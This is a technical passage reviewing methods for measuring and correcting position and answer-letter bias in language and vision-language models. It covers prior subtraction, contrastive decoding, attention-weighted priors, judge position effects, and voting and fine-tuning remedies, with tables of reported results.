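Guda and colleagues also list PriDe's scores for each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging the changes in those scores gives different results from the paper's summary averages, mentioned earlier.

| Measure | Average change in the summary | Average change from the detailed scores | Combinations in which it rose |
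|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +42% | +4% | 4 of 12 |
| Recall spread | −24% | +6% | 9 of 12 |
| CKLD | +43% | +75% | 3 of 12 |
| PBM | +188% | +302% | 11 of 12 |

The detailed scores do not show that PriDe generally lowered recall spread, but they do show large accuracy gains in a few places. The largest was for Llama-3.2-3B on the science test QASC, where accuracy rose from 48.9% to 87.2%. CKLD fell in nine combinations, but its average change was positive because of one increase from a tiny starting value.

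Only the rise in PBM appears clearly in both versions. That rise does not prove that more answers changed, because PBM also rises when a correction makes the probabilities more extreme. Ok and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the apparent benefit of a correction depends on the measure. That conclusion still holds despite the discrepancy, but the summary percentages are too unreliable to show how large the effect is.

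*Beyond Performance* made the point in 2024 that accuracy may improve while much of the bias remains, and that bias may disappear without changing accuracy. It tested ten models on 279 tasks and measured bias in two ways. One is the standard deviation of accuracy across labels, divided by overall accuracy. The other is how far the average predicted probabilities are from even. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every input is only 0.05 from even on the second measure, but it always answers "yes".

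With at most two examples in the prompt, the first measure was 0.6 or more for all the Llama-2 models, meaning they did well on some labels and badly on others. With eight examples, it fell to around 0.4. Contextual calibration made the bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration often reduced the bias, but it mostly failed when instruction-tuned models had eight or more examples.

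However, accuracy and bias generally improved or worsened together under both methods. The study is therefore better evidence that bias remains after correction than that accuracy and bias change independently. Part of this link comes from how the first measure is calculated. If accuracy on two labels rises from 40% and 60% to 70% and 90%, the gap stays at 20 points, but the measure falls from 0.20 to 0.125.

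The paper's own correction estimates the prior from the model's predictions on the examples in the prompt. It performed best of the three calibration methods, and with eight or 16 examples it also left the least bias. Fine-tuning on 16 examples raised accuracy and made the labels more equal, but it moved the average probabilities further from even.

### Yes/no questions about images

A related method for vision-language models is contrastive decoding, which aims to reduce hallucinations, such as reporting an object that isn't in the picture. It runs the model on the real input and on a degraded version, such as an image with added noise, and moves the answer away from the degraded prediction. For a yes/no question, with λ as the strength of the contrast,

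new log-odds = (1 + λ) · observed log-odds − λ · degraded log-odds

Dividing the contrastive decoding log-odds by 1 + λ doesn't change the answer, and it gives the observed log-odds minus λ/(1 + λ) times the log-odds from the degraded input. At the usual setting of λ = 1, contrastive decoding therefore gives the same answer as prior subtraction with a correction strength of 0.5 and a separate prior for each question, estimated from the degraded input.

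Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this method improves scores by changing how often the model says "yes". They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where "yes" is correct for half the questions. The table shows results for the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two parts of the benchmark. VCD is the version of contrastive decoding that adds noise to the image.

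| Part of POPE | Accuracy without VCD | "Yes" answers without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | "Yes" answers with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | 80.9% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

VCD raised the share of "yes" answers both times, which helped where the model had said "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had already said "yes" too often. The share rose because the model said "yes" only 28.2% and 41.3% of the time on the degraded images, and subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes".

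Yin and colleagues then tried two methods unrelated to hallucination. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" when "yes" and "no" had similar probabilities. Both produced gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

A year later, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion using a different method in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They added one constant to the log-odds of "yes" for every question in a set of 9,000 POPE questions. The best constant raised LLaVA's accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of three contrastive methods did. They chose the constant on the same questions, which gives it a small advantage, but fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

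In the paper's counts, the uncorrected model wrongly answered "yes" about 260 times and wrongly answered "no", missing an object that was there, about 1,050 times. Because most of the mistakes were false "no" answers, a general push towards "yes" can raise accuracy. VCD also pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers, the hallucinations it was supposed to correct, further towards "yes".

The shifts had some relation to the truth. One method, which keeps only the least informative parts of the image for its degraded run, pushed answers towards "yes" by an average of 3.11 in log-odds when the object was present and 1.61 when it was absent, but it still pushed most hallucinations in the wrong direction. This part of the study covers one model and one benchmark, so contrastive decoding may work better elsewhere.

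Some published gains come instead from switching off random sampling. Contrastive methods usually discard any answer whose probability is below a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable answer's. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would produce "yes" about one time in 11. The rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is below a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers "no". Always choosing the most probable answer would give the same improvement without a second run of the model.

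## When the bias depends on the input

A global prior averages the model's letter preferences across questions, so opposite preferences can cancel out. For example, two questions might each have two options, X and Y, with the content favouring X by 3:2 in both, while the model's letter preference is 2:1 for A on the first question and 2:1 for B on the second.

| | Odds of A to B with X at A | Odds of A to B with X at B | Answers |
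|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3:1 | 4:3 | A both times |
| Question 2 | 3:4 | 1:3 | B both times |

The two questions have priors of (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), which average to (0.50, 0.50), so dividing by the average prior changes nothing. Most measures of bias don't detect the problem either. The model chooses each letter half the time, so the positional skew is zero. If X is correct, accuracy is 50% with X at either letter, so the placement range is also zero. Only the flip rate, at 100%, detects the bias. Dividing each question's odds by its own prior odds would make X the answer in all four runs.

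### A preference that changes with the target

In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a preference that seems to depend on where the correct answer is. They gave vision-language models a caption and several photographs of everyday scenes from the MS-COCO dataset, and asked for the number of the matching photograph (the target).

With eight images per question, LLaVA-OneVision-8B chose position 7 in 49% of cases and never chose position 4. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the target was at position 7 and 0% when it was at position 4. Its overall accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

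A strong but fixed preference for position 7 could produce the same figures, so the researchers also averaged the model's logits separately for each target position. The eight average logits were nearly the same whether the target was at position 6, 7 or 8. Subtracting a constant from each position's logit would leave the three sets nearly the same, so the corrected model would still give one answer for all three targets, and that answer can be right for only one of them.

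The model's attention weights suggest that it had recognised the matching photograph, although identical profiles could also mean that it had not. These weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its input as it computes the next token. In five examples with the target at position 4, the model attended most to the photograph at 4 but gave position 3 the highest logit.

On the full eight-image test, choosing the photograph with the most attention, after correcting for attention's own position bias, was 91.2% accurate overall and between 87% and 96% accurate at every position. The model therefore contained information about which photograph was correct, but that information had little influence on its answer.

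The preference was mainly for the position rather than the digit that named it. It persisted when the researchers replaced the numbers with letters, Roman numerals or words such as "first". With four images and number words, accuracy was 0.5% when the target was the third image.

### Using attention to choose the prior

The remedy uses a different prior for each target position, and attention to judge which one applies:

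1. Take five example questions with known answers and rotate the images so that the target visits every position.
2. For each target position i, average the model's probability for every position j. The result is a table of observed profiles, P(j | i).
3. Remove the part that comes from recognising the target. The method assumes that recognition multiplies the target's probability by a fixed factor γ, so it divides each P(i | i) by γ. What remains is the bias profile for target position i.
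4. For a new question, read how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to each image, in the two layers that attend most to the images. Divide by the average attention each position received in the rotated examples, sharpen the result, and rescale it to sum to 1. This gives π, an estimate of how likely the target is to be at each position.
5. Average the bias profiles, weighted by π, and divide the observed prediction by this average.

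In symbols, the prior for one question is

prior(j) = π(1) · bias(j | 1) + … + π(N) · bias(j | N)

where N is the number of images. An example with three images shows what this adds. Suppose the model's average predictions are the same for targets at positions 2 and 3, and γ is 7.

| Target position | Average prediction for positions 1, 2, 3 | Bias profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.60, 0.10 |
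| 2 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.03 |

For a new question, the model predicts (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). Dividing by the average of the three predictions selects position 3 whether the target is at position 2 or 3. The new method chooses position 3 if π puts 90% there and 5% on each of the others (ratios 1.0, 1.1 and 4.9), and position 2 if π puts the 90% there instead (ratios 1.0, 4.5 and 1.1).

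### Results on three models

Xian and colleagues tested 1,000 questions, each in five random orders. The table covers questions whose wrong photographs were drawn at random.

| Model and number of images | Accuracy: before | PriDe | New method | Recall spread: before | PriDe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 4 | 51.7% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 36.3 | 36.2 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B, 4 | 67.5% | 68.0% | 98.7% | 25.4 | 33.1 | 0.9 |
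| InternVL3-8B, 4 | 69.0% | 76.3% | 94.8% | 28.4 | 18.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 8 | 28.7% | 34.6% | 93.1% | 28.9 | 30.4 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B, 8 | 31.6% | 41.5% | 94.9% | 38.8 | 34.5 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, 8 | 51.0% | 54.5% | 90.5% | 31.3 | 29.9 | 13.9 |

PriDe raised accuracy every time, but it left most of the recall spread in place and sometimes increased it. LLaVA-OneVision chose the same photograph in all five orders for 0.1% of the eight-image questions without correction, 1.0% with PriDe and 84.1% with the new method.

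PriDe's prior was estimated from only five sample questions here, to match the new method's budget, while Zheng and colleagues reported stable priors from samples of about 270 or more. Noise in the estimate may explain some of PriDe's weak results.

The researchers also made harder questions, in which the wrong photographs closely resembled the target. On these, PriDe gained 1.2 to 9.8 points, depending on the model and number of images, and the new method gained 15.6 to 33.4. The new method's accuracy was only 53% to 77%, because correcting the bias can't help a model distinguish photographs it confuses.

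For LLaVA-OneVision, the paper also separates the contribution of attention from the rest of the method. "Attention alone" means choosing the position with the highest π and ignoring the model's output. The last column averages the output over every rotation of the images.

| Test | Uncorrected output | Attention alone | Full method | All rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 random images | 67.5% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
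| 8 random images | 31.6% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| 4 similar images | 49.6% | 64.4% | 71.1% | 74.3% |
| 8 similar images | 24.9% | 48.5% | 55.3% | 60.2% |

Attention alone accounts for 69% to 94% of the full method's gain, so the method helps more by adding evidence that the output mostly doesn't reflect than by estimating the prior better. Averaging over the rotations does about as well without using the model's internals, but it takes four or eight runs per question.

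After a small initial set-up, the new method needs one run per question. It also needs access to the attention weights, so it can't be used with models available only through an outside company's interface.

The same settings raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on each of six other multi-image tasks. The gains were only 0.9 to 6.5 points on five of them, but accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.4% on the sixth, a test of spotting forged images.

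### Can the bias favour the correct position?

To estimate γ, Xian and colleagues assume that the bias never favours the target's position over any other. They then set γ to the largest ratio in the table of the target's probability to another position's. They describe the assumption as conservative, since it attributes all of that ratio to recognition.

The assumption doesn't fit the paper's data well. LLaVA-OneVision chose position 7 in about half of all cases, although the target was there only about an eighth of the time. That preference almost certainly helps the model when the target is at 7, so some of the 98.9% accuracy must come from the bias.

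To see what happens when the assumption fails, suppose a model chooses between two positions, with a fixed 4:1 preference for position 1 and visual evidence that favors the target 3:1. The odds of position 1 to position 2 are then 12:1 when the target is at 1 and 4:3 when it is at 2. The method sets γ to 12 instead of the true value, 3. Its bias profiles are therefore 1:1 for a target at 1 and 16:1 for a target at 2, although the true preference is 4:1 in both cases.

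If attention identifies the target correctly, the method still chooses the right answer despite these errors. Dividing 12:1 by 1:1 leaves position 1 ahead, and dividing 4:3 by 16:1 puts position 2 ahead by 12:1. But if the target is at position 1 and attention wrongly points to position 2 with certainty, the method divides 12:1 by 16:1 and chooses position 2. Dividing by the true preference, 4:1, would have kept position 1 ahead regardless of where attention pointed.

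An overestimate of γ thus makes the correction give too much weight to attention. This does little harm on random photographs, where attention is nearly always right, but could do more on similar ones. The paper does not compare other values of γ, so the amount of harm is unknown.

### Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed

A correction can also miss part of the bias when the input comes from a new source. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that uses the first steps of a coding agent's run to predict whether the run will succeed. If the predictor's confidence is at least 95%, the user can stop the run early and save the cost of the remaining steps. The data came from ten agents working on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it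 to the tenth, repeating this until each agent had been left out once.

Agents succeed at different rates, so a predictor trained on some agents starts from the wrong success rate for a new one. Cao corrected for this with the formula for changed label frequencies, using each new agent's true success rate. The result is close to the best that correcting the frequencies alone could do, because it relies on a rate that a user would not know in advance.

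After the correction, average overconfidence fell from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for predictions of success.

One agent, gemini-3-pro, accounts for almost all of the improvement in the failure gap. Its recorded success rate was 100%, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong, and the correction reduced their confidence to zero. Without those 25 predictions, the paper's counts imply a gap of 0.042 before any correction.

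Among the other nine agents, three gaps of 0.10 or more remained:

| Agent and prediction | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, success | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| claude-4.5-opus-high, failure | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| claude-opus-4.6, failure | 0.111 | 0.105 |

If gpt-5-mini's failures often begin like other agents' successes, correcting the success rate can't fix the predictions. Cao did not test this explanation or any other.

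Such errors were not widespread. When one predictor scored two unseen agents, the median difference between their gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure. Two of the three large gaps (gpt-5-mini's and claude-opus-4.6's) passed all the further checks on SWE-bench, but neither was confirmed on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor never reached 95% confidence in gpt-5-mini's success there, and its 45 predictions of failure for claude-opus-4.6 were too few to show a clear gap.

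### How common the problem is in text models

For answer letters in text, much of the preference seems to be shared between questions. In Ok and colleagues' tests, the changing answers tended towards the letters that each model's global prior favoured. On four-option tests, the median cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.87, compared with −0.10 when the prior's letters were shuffled. A similarity of 1 means the patterns point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. But this measure compares averages, so opposite preferences on individual questions would cancel out, as in the two-question example.

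A preference may also grow as questions get harder, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues found with photographs. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, looked for this in 189 language models on 31,554 questions. They fitted a statistical model in which each language model has a fixed preference among answer positions and a second pattern of preferences that gains weight when a question is too hard for that language model.

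The full statistical model correctly predicted which option a language model would choose 70.7% of the time. Without the difficulty-dependent pattern, it was right 70.5% of the time, and without the fixed preference, 70.6%. These figures suggest that adding a difficulty-dependent preference to a fixed one explains little more on average. Position preferences could still matter, because when one part is removed, the other can partly make up for it. Neither part would capture a preference specific to one question.

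The language of the question can matter more. In Li and colleagues' tests with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a placement range of 2.9 points in English and 2.6 in Chinese, but 29.5 in Arabic. Qwen3-30B had a range of 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 in all five languages. A prior estimated in English could therefore be adequate in another language for one model but almost useless for a different one.

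The prior also changes from input to input when each input comes with its own labeled examples, because the prior depends on those examples. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, compared a prior shared across a batch with one estimated separately for each input's prompt. They used two Qwen2.5 models and eight classification datasets, and chose three examples per input by word overlap.

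| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| One shared prior | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| A prior for each input | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Surprise calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

On average, the separate priors did no better than the shared one. They did better in seven of the 16 comparisons, worse in eight and the same in one. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.1% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 86.7% to 77.0% on YouTube spam. Each input's prior takes many extra runs to estimate, and noise in the estimate can cancel the benefit of a closer fit.

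Tan and colleagues got better results by predicting how the prior changes. Their method, surprise calibration, measures how improbable each example's label was under the model and feeds these values to a small neural network, which estimates the correction. The network must be trained on labelled data, but each new input requires no extra runs of the model.

Some preferences follow an option's wording rather than its letter. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour famous names, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. If the famous options appear at random letters, the average letter prior is uniform and can't reveal the preference. Reordering the options can't reveal it either.

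The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that kept the same questions but replaced random wrong options with more famous ones. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several smaller models showed no such drop, and Gemma-2-9b improved from 29.3% to 33.6%.

Abdallah and colleagues also estimate a fame prior for each question and divide by it, which raised accuracy by up to 54.1 points under strong pressure from famous wrong options. Gains in that setting are hard to interpret because the right answer is always the least famous in the version with the most famous wrong options. A program that always chose the least famous name would score 100% on that version.

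Together, the text studies show that the bias can change with the language, the examples and the options. They don't show that it usually varies enough between questions to make a global prior useless, and none measures how many questions there are on which the model's preference is opposite to its average preference.

### Comparing priors from different subsets

A user can check for the problem by estimating the prior separately on several groups of questions. Questions are easy to group by topic or language, and they can also be grouped by difficulty, using human ratings or the share of other models that answer correctly. Each group needs its own sample of questions with rotated answer options, and the prompt must be the same for every group.

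For example, the prior might favour A over B by 0.7 in log-odds on biology questions and B over A by 0.1 on law questions. Subtracting the average would correct neither group accurately. To check whether the difference is more than noise, the user can repeatedly split the same questions at random into groups of the same sizes and record the difference between the groups' priors each time. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the random ones, separate priors are worth testing.

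Applying one group's prior to another group shows how much harm a mismatch does. Xian and colleagues did this for LLaVA-OneVision with four images, using MS-COCO and Flickr8k, a second collection of photographs.

| Prior estimated on | Tested on | No correction | PriDe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k, random images | MS-COCO, random images | 67.5% | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| MS-COCO, random images | Flickr8k, random images | 57.6% | 64.4% | 95.9% |
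| MS-COCO, random images | MS-COCO, similar images | 49.6% | 43.0% | 65.9% |
| MS-COCO, similar images | MS-COCO, random images | 67.5% | 68.9% | 97.0% |

PriDe lowered accuracy in two of the four cases. On similar images, accuracy was 43.0% with a prior estimated on random images and 53.8% with one estimated on similar images. Each prior was estimated from only five sample questions, so some of this difference may be noise.

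Splitting by target position requires knowing the correct answers. The target's own score rises wherever it is placed, so the comparison has to be between two positions that both hold wrong options. If the prior is fixed and the wrong options are in random order, position 1's average log-odds lead over position 2 should be the same with the target at position 3 as with the target at position 4. If the lead is 0.5 in one case and −0.5 in the other, the bias depends on the target's position.

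The remedy depends on which split of the inputs shows a difference. If the bias differs by language or topic, the user knows which applies to a new question and can choose the matching prior. If it differs by the target's position, the user doesn't know that position and needs other evidence, such as attention, to choose a prior. Without such evidence, the user can average the answers over several orders.

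Preferences can still vary within a group after a careful split, as in the opening example. PriDe already computes a prior for each sample question before averaging them, so the user can inspect the individual values without further computation. In that example, the priors for A are 0.67 and 0.33, so the uniform average matches neither question.

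## Generated answers, hidden probabilities and other corrections

Prior subtraction needs the probabilities a model gives the answer letters immediately after the question. But many models now write their reasoning before they answer, and some providers return only the finished text.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons for a page and concludes that option B is right may give B a probability of 0.99 when it writes the letter, with the other three letters sharing the rest equally. B's log-odds lead over each of them is then 5.7, so by the margin rule, subtracting a prior that favours B by 0.69 doesn't change the answer. If a preference for B influenced the answer, it did so while the model was writing its reasoning.

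The correction should therefore apply to the distribution over final answers, taken across all the reasoning the model might have written. A single run doesn't reveal this distribution, so the user has to estimate it by running the model several times and counting the answers.

Reasoning reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* compares direct and step-by-step answers from Llama-3.1-8B. As before, consistency is how often the model chooses the same content when the options are reordered.

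| Test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Consistency, direct | Consistency, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (response pairs) | 59.6% | 68.7% | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench (response pairs) | 60.5% | 67.5% | 31.5% | 76.2% |
| JudgeBench (response pairs) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.0% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 84.2% |
| TinyMMLU | 54.2% | 62.4% | 68.9% | 74.3% |
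| GPQA | 27.3% | 24.5% | 40.0% | 53.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose by 11.6 points, but consistency rose by only 1.7. On JudgeBench, the model still changed its verdict on about half of the pairs when the two responses swapped places.

Letter preferences also still account for some of the differences between models after reasoning. Ok and colleagues split the variation in pooled SD between their open models into a part due to the flip rate, a part due to the positional skew and a part the two share. On the same combinations of model and benchmark, the skew accounted for 30% of the variation with step-by-step reasoning and 21% with direct letter probabilities. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign that reasoning makes the skew irrelevant.

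Newer closed models may have a much weaker letter preference to correct. When Ok and colleagues compared reordering the options with repeating the question unchanged, they also recorded which positions the changing answers fell in. The positional skew was 0.019 for gpt-6.1-sol, 0.011 for gpt-6-luna and 0.026 for gpt-5.6-terra, and a conservative test detected no letter preference in any of them. Subtracting a letter prior would do almost nothing for a model like gpt-6-luna, whose answers change often but without favouring any letter.

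### Estimating probabilities from sampled answers

Zheng and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers per question. The standard error of a frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. For an option with a probability of 25%, that is 4.3 percentage points, so the measured frequency will usually fall between 17% and 33%, and halving the error would take 400 samples per question.

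| True probability | Standard error with 100 samples | Chance that the option never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.3 points | almost none |
| 5% | 2.2 points | 0.6% |
| 2% | 1.4 points | 13% |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 37% |

These errors are large compared with the gaps between answers' probabilities that prior subtraction adjusts. In the first worked example, A had a probability of 0.40 and B had 0.32. B would appear more often than A in about one in six sets of 100 samples.

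An option that never appears causes a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. PriDe averages the log-probabilities over the rotations, so a single zero count gives that letter a prior of zero for the question. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, but the result depends on the number. If a letter never appears in 100 samples, adding 1 to each of the four counts gives it a probability of 0.0096, and adding 0.1 gives 0.0010. The choice between them moves the letter's average log-probability over four rotations by 0.57, nearly as much as the head start in the worked example.

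Averaging the plain frequencies over many questions before taking the logarithm avoids most zeros. It also means that estimating the global prior takes only a few samples per question. Sampling one answer for each of the four rotations of 500 questions gives 2,000 answers, enough to measure each letter's share to within roughly one or two percentage points.

Applying the prior takes more samples than estimating it. One sampled answer per question gives no margin to subtract the prior from, and knowing that the model favours A doesn't show which of its A answers are wrong. Recovering the margins takes many samples per question, and it is simpler to use those samples to vary the order of the options. With twenty samples, a user can draw five for each of four rotations and take the content chosen most often as the answer. This largely cancels a shared letter preference without estimating it.

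Access to log-probabilities depends on the provider, the model and its settings, so a user should check the current documentation for the exact model. Some interfaces list only the few most probable tokens. If an answer letter is missing from the list, its probability has a known upper limit but no exact value, and setting it to zero causes the same problem as a zero count.

### Questions with several correct answers

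In a question with one correct answer, only the ranking of the options matters. If several options can be correct, the number selected matters too. The simplest method selects every option whose probability exceeds a threshold, so the size of each probability also matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the observed prediction is (0.60, 0.21, 0.11, 0.08). Only A is selected. Dividing by a prior of (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and renormalizing gives (0.43, 0.30, 0.16, 0.11), which has the same ranking but selects both A and B.

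*SATA-BENCH* tests PriDe on such questions, which have between 3 and 15 options. A prior for three options can't be applied to fifteen, so the researchers estimated a separate prior for each number of options. Only 52 of the 1,650 questions had three options, so they used longer lists to get extra estimates for shorter ones. For example, if the first three values of a ten-option prior are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.05, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.32, 0.54, 0.14) as an extra estimate for three options. This method misses any preference for the last option, because C is last in a list of three but not in a list of ten.

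Applied directly, PriDe lowered the share of questions answered exactly right by 27% to 45% of its starting value in all seven models. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because raising a threshold usually reduces wrong selections and increases missed answers, whereas here both increased. The losses were also similar across very different models, which suggests that the problem lies more in the procedure than in the models' own biases.

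The same correction helped inside a procedure called Choice Funnel:

1. Divide the letter probabilities by the prior and select the top option.
2. Stop if its corrected probability is above 90%.
3. Otherwise remove it, give the remaining options new letters, and ask again.
4. After the first selection, add the option "None of the above", and stop if the model chooses it.

The table gives the share of questions answered exactly right by three of the models.

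| Method | Model runs | Phi-3 7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,650 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| PriDe, then threshold | 2,534 | 1.8% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A yes/no question for each option | 15,517 | 25.5% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Choice Funnel with PriDe | 4,803–6,339 | 29.3% | 19.9% | 20.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking the model repeatedly. Without PriDe, Choice Funnel scored 26.0% with Phi-3. Subtracting the prior with PriDe added 3.3 points for Phi-3, 2.4 for Llama and 3.8 for Bloomz. Only the top option counts in each round, which is the situation PriDe was designed for.

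### Models as judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two responses is better. One extra run with the responses swapped covers both possible orders, but the model may be strongly biased towards the response that comes first.

CalibraEval, which Haitao Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, adjusts a judge's probabilities to keep its verdict the same when the responses are swapped. It learns the adjustment without labels for which response is better. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* compares it with PriDe on three models and four judging tests. CalibraEval raised consistency in eight of the 12 combinations and PriDe in 11, and PriDe's consistency was higher in nine. Another team ran CalibraEval here, so the results may understate its performance, but they give no reason to prefer it to PriDe, which is simpler.

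Both methods need probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, estimate the position preference from recorded verdicts instead. They model the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response as

sensitivity · (quality of first − quality of second) + position preference

and fit all the terms together over thousands of comparisons. Sensitivity measures how strongly the judge reacts to differences in quality. The full version adds terms for response length and for whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. The position preference plays the role of a global prior: one number per judge, in log-odds, that the model separates from the content.

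Their work also shows that the common practice of asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities can understate the difference between two responses. For example, a judge might pick the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, a position preference of 2.2 in log-odds. If response X is better than Y by 0.5 in log-odds, the judge prefers X 94% of the time when X comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 54.6%, or 0.18 in log-odds, which is only about a third of the actual difference. Averaging the two log-odds, 2.7 and −1.7, would recover the 0.5 exactly.

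When two responses are nearly equal in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of 1 − D². D is the share of times the judge picks the first response minus the share of times it picks the second, when the two are equally good. Here D is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. Averaging still removes the bias towards the first response, but a system that weights judges by their sensitivity would wrongly treat this judge as poor.

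Liu and colleagues found the predicted shrinkage in real judges. On one dataset, averaging over both orders gave Llama-4-Scout 54% of the sensitivity estimated by the position-adjusted fit, although the median across judges was 93%. Across four datasets with 65,208 verdicts, adding the position term cut prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, as in the ranking from human votes. Predictions of individual human votes improved only slightly, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

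OSCAR ranks models and weighs judges. It can't correct a single verdict when the user has only the letter, and its one position term can't capture a preference that varies from question to question.

### Voting, training and pruning

Other corrections leave the prior alone and combine answers from several orders, or change the model itself.

| Correction | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over reordered options | Text output | One run per order, less with cached computation |
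| Fine-tuning for equal probabilities | Model weights | Minutes of training, then one run per question |
| Reinforcement learning across orders | Model weights and correct answers | A full training run, then one run per question |
| Pruning output weights | Model weights | Minutes of preparation, then one run per question |
| Adding an extra option | Text output | A few more tokens per question |

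Voting over different option orders normally processes the same question again for each order. Guda and colleagues avoid this by processing the question once, storing the model's internal results, and reusing them for every order. If the question has 60 tokens and the options have 40, four rotations normally require processing 400 tokens. Caching reduces this to 60 + 4 · 40 = 220 tokens, or 2.2 times a single run. The ratio falls as the question gets longer, reaching 1.11 if the question includes a 1,000-token passage. Even with caching, all 24 orders of the short question would take about ten times the tokens of one run.

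In the paper's tests, caching saved 36% to 55% of the tokens and 84% to 95% of the running time. The time savings were probably larger because the method also processes the orders in parallel. Voting raised accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were on QASC, but the paper lists two different starting scores for some models on that dataset. On the other datasets, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 7.1 points in eight of nine combinations and fell in the ninth, Phi-2 on ARC.

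Guda and colleagues also fine-tune models to give each option's content the same probability whatever order the options appear in. They use rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small adjustment to some of them. For a 3,000-by-3,000 table of weights, the adjustment has 6,000 numbers to train instead of nine million. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it took between 91 and 143 seconds.

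The results depend heavily on the model and the dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell from 81% to 21% on the medical test MedMCQA, but accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 32.1%. On ARC, the share fell from 52% to 14% and accuracy rose slightly. Qwen2.5-3B's answers became only slightly more stable on three of the four datasets.

Transfer to new questions can fail completely. After training on telecommunications questions, Llama scored 13.7% on QASC, down from 48.9% and close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. Almost every answer changed when the options were reversed, yet the PBM, the measure that the training minimises, fell from 0.0046 to 0.0012. The model had apparently learned to give all the options similar probabilities. The training objective includes a term meant to prevent this, but it failed on the new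 questions.

Permutation-aware reinforcement learning rewards correct answers as well as consistent ones, because a model can be consistently wrong. The model answers each training question in five orders, which are the four rotations and the reverse. An answer gains a point for being correct and another for matching the content chosen most often across the orders, and loses a point for failing either test. Training reinforces answers that score above the average across all five orders, so an answer isn't reinforced merely because its order was easy.

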